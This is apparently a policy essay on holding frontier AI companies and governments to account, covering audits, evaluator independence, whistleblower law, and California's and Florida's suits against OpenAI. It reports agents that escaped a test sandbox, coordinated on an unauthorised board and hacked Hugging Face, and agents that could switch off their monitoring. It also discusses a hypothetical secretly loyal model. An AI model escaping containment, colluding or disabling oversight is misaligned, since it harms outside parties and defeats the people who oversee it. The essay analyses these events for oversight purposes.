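Depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. That is much of what an auditor would need in the private-access case, but none of the announced tasks covers who may use the models or for what. Apollo also assumes in its question that the developer's intentions are the right standard, but a model secretly loyal to the company head would be doing what one of its developers intended. Apollo might still find the loyalty by accident, since hidden aims could leave similar traces whether or not a developer intended them.

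### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | The model | Safeguards | The company's own policy | Leaders' use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Not directly | Through a review of internal controls | Yes | Catastrophic risks only |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | If the company chooses |
| EU Act and code | Yes | Yes | Mainly for companies that signed the code | Probably not, if the model stays off the market |
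| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, at very large developers | Yes, at very large developers | Yes | Catastrophic risks only |
| White House Accord | Left to the company | Yes | Left to the company | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's agreements | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Not announced |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Not announced |

No scheme requires an auditor to check whether a company head is using a model to gain power, unless her conduct also threatens mass casualties or huge property damage. The schemes differ more in how they treat the auditor than in what they require the auditor to check.

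| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The law sets rules | A redacted report within 30 days | The state can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company | By agreement | No duty to publish findings | A court may consider the audit |
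| EU Act and code | The company, or the AI Office for its own tests | Models and documents | Summaries in some cases | Orders and fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, which must use a licensed verifier if it is very large | Records, staff and systems | A redacted report within 30 days | A correction plan; suspension if the danger is imminent |
| White House Accord | The company chooses; no rule on pay | No rule | No rule | No rule |
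| OpenAI's agreements | The company chooses; METR takes no pay from AI companies | Broad, but fixed by task | Public reports to come | OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic and Accenture | The company | Similar to an employee's | No agreed standard | Anthropic decides |

A developer that refused an audit for a year would risk a penalty of $1 million in Illinois for a first violation, but up to $365 million under the federal bill. For a company with billions in revenue, the Illinois fine might be less than the cost of the audit.

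### Evaluators' budgets, time and independence

The evaluators are far smaller than the companies they check. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Two METR employees and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and METR accepted no payment for that work. Vals AI, which evaluates models for profit, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

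Evaluators who refuse payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that it needs companies' permission to study unreleased models and gets some free computing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't sell for some time.

Evaluators also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five working days before its release but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its tests and disclosed the problem. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' abilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former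 OpenAI researcher, thinks evaluators will have to accept such terms until a law gives them a right to better ones.

Embedded evaluators may have more time, since they don't have to finish before a particular release. But the company can end the arrangement. A contract could reduce this risk by fixing the evaluators' term, requiring the company to explain publicly why it ended the term early, and letting the evaluators publish without the company's approval.

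### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

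OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would soon give details, as it did in November. CNBC presents both accounts but not the messages that led to the dismissals, and without those messages outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee might break a real confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information the evaluator needed.

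AI companies have secrets worth protecting, such as weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. But if staff can't tell what they may share, many will share nothing, and the evaluator will mostly hear from people management has chosen. A company could avoid this by telling its staff in writing that they may answer any question from an approved evaluator, and by letting the evaluator contact any of them in private. If the company suspects an employee of abusing this freedom, someone other than the employee's managers should review the case before any dismissal.

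### Protection for whistleblowers

The law protects only some of the employees who might expose a company head. Illinois's SB 315 bars developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who disclose violations of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the Act's internal reporting rules among the features that go beyond the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) mentions confidential channels for reports. But an employee who revealed the eight private accounts might have no protection, because the accounts may not violate the Act.

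California's SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The list doesn't include independent evaluators, so an employee who goes to one first could lose the protection they would have had by going to the attorney general. Adding evaluators approved by the company or a regulator would be a simple improvement. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

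The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions the American Leadership in AI Act, a package that would support them. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a serious incident to the government in confidence, but as introduced it does not ban retaliation, which is a serious omission because the bill relies on verifiers' access to staff.

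### Private verifiers or government review

Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that AI changes too fast for officials to write detailed tests into law. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to license verifiers, who would compete and improve their methods. OpenAI backs this part of the bill. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, accepts that verifiers might start "rubber-stamping" the AI companies they depend on for income, and sees government oversight as the remedy.

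The bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. That threat might work for ordinary failures, but after a catastrophe or a seizure of power, revocation would come too late. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Few small organisations would assess a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage without this immunity, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

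Government reviewers wouldn't need to please a client, and the government can order a company to stop. Ted Lieu, a Democratic leader in the House, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. But it covers systems that companies offer to others, so it would also miss a model that a company uses only internally. Government review also gives officials a way to pressure companies, which is a concern after the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over models only to the Secretary of Commerce and let companies appeal to a court, though normally only after a final order.

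Other critics doubt that outside checks will change much. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) profiles Bogen, a former Meta manager now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. She argues that testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. In a paper she co-wrote, she warns of capture and of rules that shield large companies from competition, and adds that a focus on catastrophes may miss harms to civil rights.

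Competition is less of a worry with the FRONTIER Act than with a rule that covers every developer. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it applies only to a handful of companies and would spare start-ups. The risk of capture is harder to dismiss, because developers choose and pay the verifiers who judge them. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result, but a verifier could still lose the next contract over an unfavorable finding.

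Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors, much as a central pool did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would start under an industry body. Having a regulator collect the money would be safer, since companies could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report.

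Better funding wouldn't help an auditor if the evidence was already gone. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time of the events. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports for years but doesn't expressly require them to log who uses their models. A short addition could require developers to record every grant of access to their strongest models, including why it was granted and who approved it, and to immediately send a copy to a body the company head doesn't control. An auditor could then find the eight accounts without proving that they might cause a catastrophe.

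## Lawsuits and prosecutions against AI companies and their leaders

An auditor can find misconduct, but usually only a court can make a company pay for it or send someone to prison. Courts can also force companies to hand over documents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

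### Private suits, civil enforcement and prosecution

| | Who can start it | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suit | Someone who suffered harm, or shareholders acting for their company | That the claim is more likely true than not, usually including fault and a link to the harm | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages, and injunctions |
| Civil enforcement | An attorney general or regulator | Usually the same standard, but often without an injured customer | Penalties, surrender of profits, and injunctions |
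| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent or knowledge | Fines and supervision; prison for individuals |

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

Several private suits against OpenAI concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. One victim's widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the families' and survivors' claims, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

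A plaintiff must also know enough to file a lawsuit. In the private-access case, rivals could sue over the break-ins to their computers, but they would first have to notice the break-ins and connect them to the eight friends. A US judge can dismiss a suit that alleges too few facts before the company has to hand over any documents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models in a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness, and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI announced this itself on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

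METR, which investigated the incident, and California both say that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told them to attack.

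OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". It also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta makes two claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests but didn't provide them. For example, OpenAI's published safety policy called for continuous monitoring that he says the company never put in place.

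This claim holds a company to its promises, but it could also encourage companies to promise less. California's SB 53 limits how far large frontier developers can do that by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still choose much of what it contains.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conditions harmful to a whole community, such as a polluted river. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after California cities and counties sued them over lead paint in old homes. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million order against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law didn't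 cover the marketing of a legal product. OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the weaknesses behind the July attack, so there is no nuisance left to stop.

In reply, Bonta would probably rely on his claim that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks. Some of the incidents could be much less serious than the July attack, and we can't tell from the number alone how many harmed anyone.

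| Claim | Evidence made public so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI has said so |
| About 700 agents took part | METR's investigation and the state's complaint agree |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told it |
| Agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | The state's allegation |
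| OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of escape | The state's allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's allegation; OpenAI says it has cooperated |

The words "ignored or missed" cover two different situations. Staff who saw the signs and carried on may have been reckless, but if nobody saw them, the fault would be poor monitoring. The dispute over documents matters because the company's internal messages could show which happened.

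On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. He says the company replied with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the evidence, because a judge can now rule on each request and penalise the company if it disobeys.

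California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court order requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order could do more good than the money, but a judge would have trouble deciding what is secure enough. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. According to Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally could switch off monitoring. An order that required only "monitoring" might therefore achieve little. The judge could appoint an independent expert to test the system regularly.

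OpenAI objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Those incidents are unlikely to excuse OpenAI legally, but they are a good reason to also want rules that cover every developer.

The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. California hasn't named any executives, but it has listed 100 unidentified defendants, which allows it to add people later. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

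### Florida's case against Sam Altman

In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could encourage suicide, violence and addiction. He was the first state attorney general to sue both OpenAI and its leader, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety, according to IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman, Accusing Company of Prioritizing Profits*. Nine of his ten claims are against Altman as well as the company, including negligence, selling a defectively designed product and public nuisance.

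A chief executive isn't normally liable for everything a company does, but can be liable for wrongs they personally committed, directed or approved. Florida therefore alleges that Altman chose which features went into ChatGPT and released the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports the state's claim that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation to one week to launch before Google.

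Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit brought out some of the evidence against Altman, including Greg Brockman's diary and former director Tasha McCauley's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". But evidence that Altman misled his board wouldn't prove that his decisions harmed people in Florida.

Altman lives in California and may argue that a Florida court has no power over him. OpenAI had the case moved to federal court in July, and a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The parties spent most of the case's first three months disputing which court should hear it.

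On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had just paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. According to California's complaint, as summarised by Headwaters Wire, the pause ended on 1 October, six days after OpenAI announced it. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but OpenAI decided that itself, whereas the order Florida wanted would have required independent approval.

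### Personal liability of executives

Prosecutors usually have to prove that an executive intended a crime or knew about it. In the private-access case, they might be able to prove this if the company head gave her friends accounts so that they could break into rivals' computers. Proving it would be much harder if she gave them access without asking how they would use it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes it easier to convict executives under some US laws. An executive can be guilty of an offence she neither intended nor knew about if she had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who was fined $250 because rodents had got into food in one of its warehouses. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives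 after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine mainly applies to food, drugs and some environmental offences. The main AI laws don't use it, so it wouldn't currently help anyone prosecute the head of a frontier developer over an unsafe test. A legislature could create a minor offence of allowing such a test without the required monitoring. Ignorance wouldn't protect the company head, so she would have a reason to find out about problems. As under the existing doctrine, an executive who had no power to prevent the violation would still have a defence. But the threat of prison for an honest mistake could put careful people off taking the job, so I would want such a law to list specific duties.

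Directors have a duty of oversight too. In Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large US companies are incorporated, they must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not deliberately ignore warnings. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors, who had no regular process for discussing food safety. The state's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed in 2019.

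When shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf, any money normally goes to the company, not to injured outsiders. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. Shareholders would find it difficult to claim that OpenAI's board had no safety system, because the board has a safety committee. They would have a better chance if they could prove that directors knew about repeated losses of control of AI systems and consciously did nothing.

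Executives may face greater personal risk if they lie to investors. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, but acquitted her of the charges involving patients. She was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. If the head of an AI company gave her friends private accounts on its model and lied about it to investors, she might therefore be easier to prosecute for the lie than for what her friends did with the model.

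### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Many large corporate cases end without charges against anyone at the company. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements in which US prosecutors let companies avoid a conviction. Prosecutors had charged individual officers or employees in connection with only 104 of them, or 34%. In the other cases, responsibility may have been spread across many employees, or the evidence may have been too weak, so the lack of charges doesn't show that guilty people escaped prosecution.

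Prosecutors can also charge a junior employee without charging the people who set the company's priorities. After the 737 MAX crashes, they charged one Boeing pilot with deceiving regulators, and a jury acquitted him. They charged no senior executives.

Boeing itself made a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company pays, cooperates and changes its conduct for a set period. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. In 2024 the US Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme properly. The department made another deal with Boeing in 2025, and a judge then dismissed the case without a trial.

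Guilty pleas don't necessarily change a company either. Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. Three executives pleaded guilty to minor offences under the responsible corporate officer doctrine and together paid $34.5 million, but none went to prison. Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, partly over its later marketing of opioids.

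Settlements still bring money and promises of reform years before a contested trial might, and they spare victims the risk of losing. But a state can win more at trial. Florida and New Mexico rejected the $18 billion child-safety settlement with Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population, so its share by population would be around $110 million. The state has won awards of $375 million and $567 million in court, though Meta could still get them reduced on appeal.

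Settling a case against an AI company also keeps evidence from the public. Voters, investors and other governments would learn much more from the messages sent before the Hugging Face attack than from a payment. A judge or attorney general could require any settlement to include a public account of the facts, with dangerous technical details removed.

### Other investigations

At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California did. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued the company over a school shooting, accusing it of failing to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI.

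In August, 15 attorneys general told Altman to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A letter like this helps keep evidence available, because a company that destroys documents after receiving one may face penalties in court.

National inquiries are at an earlier stage. In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An FTC case could lead to binding orders on several companies at once. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. The Senate can hold hearings and demand evidence, but it can't fine OpenAI or convict anyone. Hawley is a Republican, so he may have less power to pursue the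 inquiry when the Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting. In late September, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* still described it as an investigation into possible charges. That month, he also called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which suggests he saw gaps in existing law. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

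### Fines compared with revenue

The fines in US state AI laws are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. The table below assumes a company with revenue of $40 billion a year (about $76,000 a minute), roughly the annual rate that press reports gave for OpenAI in August 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
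| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.2 billion | 11 days |

Even the EU's fine might not outweigh the reward for launching early. Suppose the company would gain $500 million by skipping a safety test, and thinks it has a 30% chance of receiving the full $1.2 billion fine. The expected fine is $360 million, which is $140 million less than the gain. A regulator could still deter the company by threatening to order the model off the market, if the company expected to lose more than $140 million that way.

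Older consumer laws can produce much larger penalties than the new state AI laws because courts multiply them by the number of violations. New Mexico's $375 million award against Meta came from 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. In California's case against OpenAI, counting 80 losses of control once for each of the two defendants would give

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

or about five minutes' revenue. If the court instead counted a million people who saw misleading safety statements, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge could order less than the maximum, but the method of counting could still matter more than the amount per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at just $1,250 per violation.

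### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't fully compensate people for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds the company's assets. Shavell gives this as one reason to set safety rules in advance. Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest electricity company, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because it faced roughly $30 billion in claims over wildfires. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for one of the fires. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

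Compulsory insurance would make more money available and give insurers a reason to inspect a developer before something goes wrong. There is a precedent in US nuclear power, where operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. But insurers have decades of data on reactors and very little on frontier AI. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable.

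In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that when a smaller accident happens, the company should also pay damages for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a type of test has a 1% chance of causing a small hack and a 0.001% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage that nobody could pay for. The expected catastrophic damage from each test is $10 million. Since only one test in 100 causes the small hack, a court would need to add $1 billion to the damages for each hack.

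Weil's idea of awarding punitive damages for near misses would make a company pay for reckless tests while it still had the money. But nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe well enough to calculate the right amount. US courts also usually limit punitive damages to less than ten times the ordinary compensation, so judges would probably need new legislation to award more. I think the idea is still useful as a reason to take near misses seriously, even if the award is only a rough estimate.

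As in the deterrence model, none of these measures would do much to deter a controller who expected to disable the court.

### Causation and intent when an AI agent acts

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents left records and OpenAI acknowledged what they did. Other harms are harder to trace. For example, a person may have planned a shooting before using a chatbot.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a company was careless, but must still show that its product or activity caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI and other software sold from 9 December 2026, doesn't require consumers to prove carelessness and can make causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true, the court can also presume that the product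 was defective or that the defect caused the harm, though the company can challenge that presumption.

These rules apply to products on the market and certain harms to individuals, such as injury, so they may not cover damage from an internal test. A separate rule could make developers pay whenever their agents break into someone else's computer, however careful the developers had been. A company that can't contain a test cheaply is better placed to bear the cost than a stranger whose computer the test damages, though critics may worry that the rule would discourage useful research.

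Criminal law is harder to apply to autonomous agents. The main US hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If no human intended an agent to do that, careless monitoring is probably not enough for a conviction. But a person who orders an agent to hack a rival can't escape responsibility simply because software carried out the attack.

Prosecutors may also blame the person most directly involved in an accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the backup driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. If an AI test caused harm, prosecutors might similarly charge the engineer on duty and overlook the executive who had cut the monitoring budget.

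### Delay and secrecy

Large cases can take longer than the useful life of an AI model. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court reduced the award to about $500 million in 2008.

A judge can issue a temporary injunction before the trial, so it can take effect much sooner. But the judge has to act on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order could stop safe research or strengthen a competitor. Florida's request covers every new model that lacks outside approval, so a narrower order might be easier to justify. For example, a judge could prohibit tests of hacking ability on computers connected to the internet until an independent expert had checked the safeguards.

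Discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, could reveal misconduct even if the plaintiff later loses. In the private-access case, rivals who got past the early stages of a lawsuit could demand the access logs and question the company head under oath. The judge could keep security details confidential. But discovery can't recover logs that no longer exist, and an early settlement might keep the remaining evidence from the public.

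### Elected prosecutors

Most US states elect their attorneys general, which gives them a reason to choose popular cases. Uthmeier was campaigning for election when he asked the court to restrict OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads*. Bonta filed his case about two weeks after election day. The timing of these filings is not evidence for or against the accusations.

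States may also have reasons to be too lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI companies, about half of it in Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general could cost the state money by driving such companies away, but may never have to explain a decision to ignore misconduct.

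Courts limit unfair cases because an attorney general has to prove the allegations. This protection works less well before trial, when an investigation alone can damage a company or push it to settle. It also does nothing about cases that an attorney general chooses not to bring. If several states can sue, one may bring a case that another declines, but this can also expose a company to conflicting orders.

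A law could make enforcement more even by requiring every frontier developer to report losses of control in the same form, and by requiring attorneys general to publish their criteria for choosing which incidents to investigate. If OpenAI reported 80 incidents and a rival reported 200 similar ones, the public could at least ask why only OpenAI had been taken to court.

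## Checks on governments that use powerful AI

California and Florida could take an AI company to court, but holding a government to account for misusing AI is harder. A government appoints many of the people who would examine it. It can also classify the evidence, and it commands the police and soldiers who would have to enforce a judgment against it.

The US president chooses the attorney general, the head of the FBI and the federal judges, with the Senate's approval. His power over other officials grew in 2026. As Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the Supreme Court ruled in June that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal, overturning a 1935 decision. The administration has also reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. Caputo thinks the ruling makes it clearer whom the public should blame for a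 decision. But officials are badly placed to investigate the president if they could lose their jobs for displeasing him.

Secrecy hides the most dangerous uses of AI. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", but military and intelligence uses are exempt. A leader can also use force against investigators. After South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, he used his security forces to resist arrest.

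A democratic state has one advantage over a company whose founder controls the board, because some of the state's examiners hold powers that the head of government didn't give them and can't remove alone.

### Legislatures and public money

A legislature can question ministers, demand documents and refuse to pay for a programme. In the US Congress, the intelligence and armed services committees can learn about secret AI systems, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their aides must get them from the executive branch. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

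Congress can also forbid spending on a particular purpose. In 1984 it banned the use of intelligence funds to support the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. White House staff kept supporting them anyway, partly with money from secret arms sales to Iran. Withholding money therefore works only if the government can't get it elsewhere.

AI may weaken this control further. A government has to pay soldiers every month, but if it already owned its computers and models, it could run them for much less. It would still need money for electricity and repairs, but a legislature that refused next year's budget might take longer to stop it.

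Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the military and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year as an opportunity to add rules on AI, because this is easier than passing a separate law. It also predicts more oversight when the president's opponents control Congress, as the Democrats will from January 2027.

### Inspectors general and audit offices

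An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct from inside a government agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The United States has more than 70 inspectors general. With the right clearance, they can examine secret systems that no outside auditor could reach. For example, an inspector general could check an AI surveillance system's searches against the warrants that allowed them.

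Officials have several ways to stop inspectors general from investigating them. The secretary of defense can block an investigation by the department's inspector general to protect intelligence or military plans, though the inspector general must then inform Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without doing either. Eight of them sued, and a judge later ruled that the president had broken the law. She didn't reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

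A national audit office has more protection because it works for the legislature. In the United States, this office is GAO. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. GAO can check whether a department follows its own rules on AI, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, so it depends on cooperation in the area where misuse would be hardest to see. Forethought wants Congress to expand GAO's capacity to audit military and intelligence AI.

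### Courts

Courts can order a government to stop, but only if someone brings a case, and people can't easily challenge a system they don't know about. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages. People whose benefits had stopped in the automated-orders case could sue because they would notice the loss, but people on a secret AI watchlist probably couldn't, since they may not know they are on it.

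The government can also keep evidence out of court by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, when widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The justices let the government withhold the report without reading it themselves. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

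A special court secretly reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, so judges can handle classified material. But that court usually hears only from the government. Any court also needs someone to carry out its orders, and the US marshals who enforce federal judgments work for the Justice Department.

### Impeachment

In the United States, the House can impeach a president by a simple majority, and no court can block the impeachment. Removal takes two-thirds of the Senate, so the president's own party can usually prevent it. The House has impeached three presidents, Trump twice, and the Senate has removed none of them. Legislators judging secret uses of AI would also depend on what their committees had managed to find out.

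South Korea has removed two presidents since 2017. The second, Yoon, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 during a conflict with the opposition majority in the National Assembly. He banned political activity and sent soldiers and police to the assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to lift martial law.

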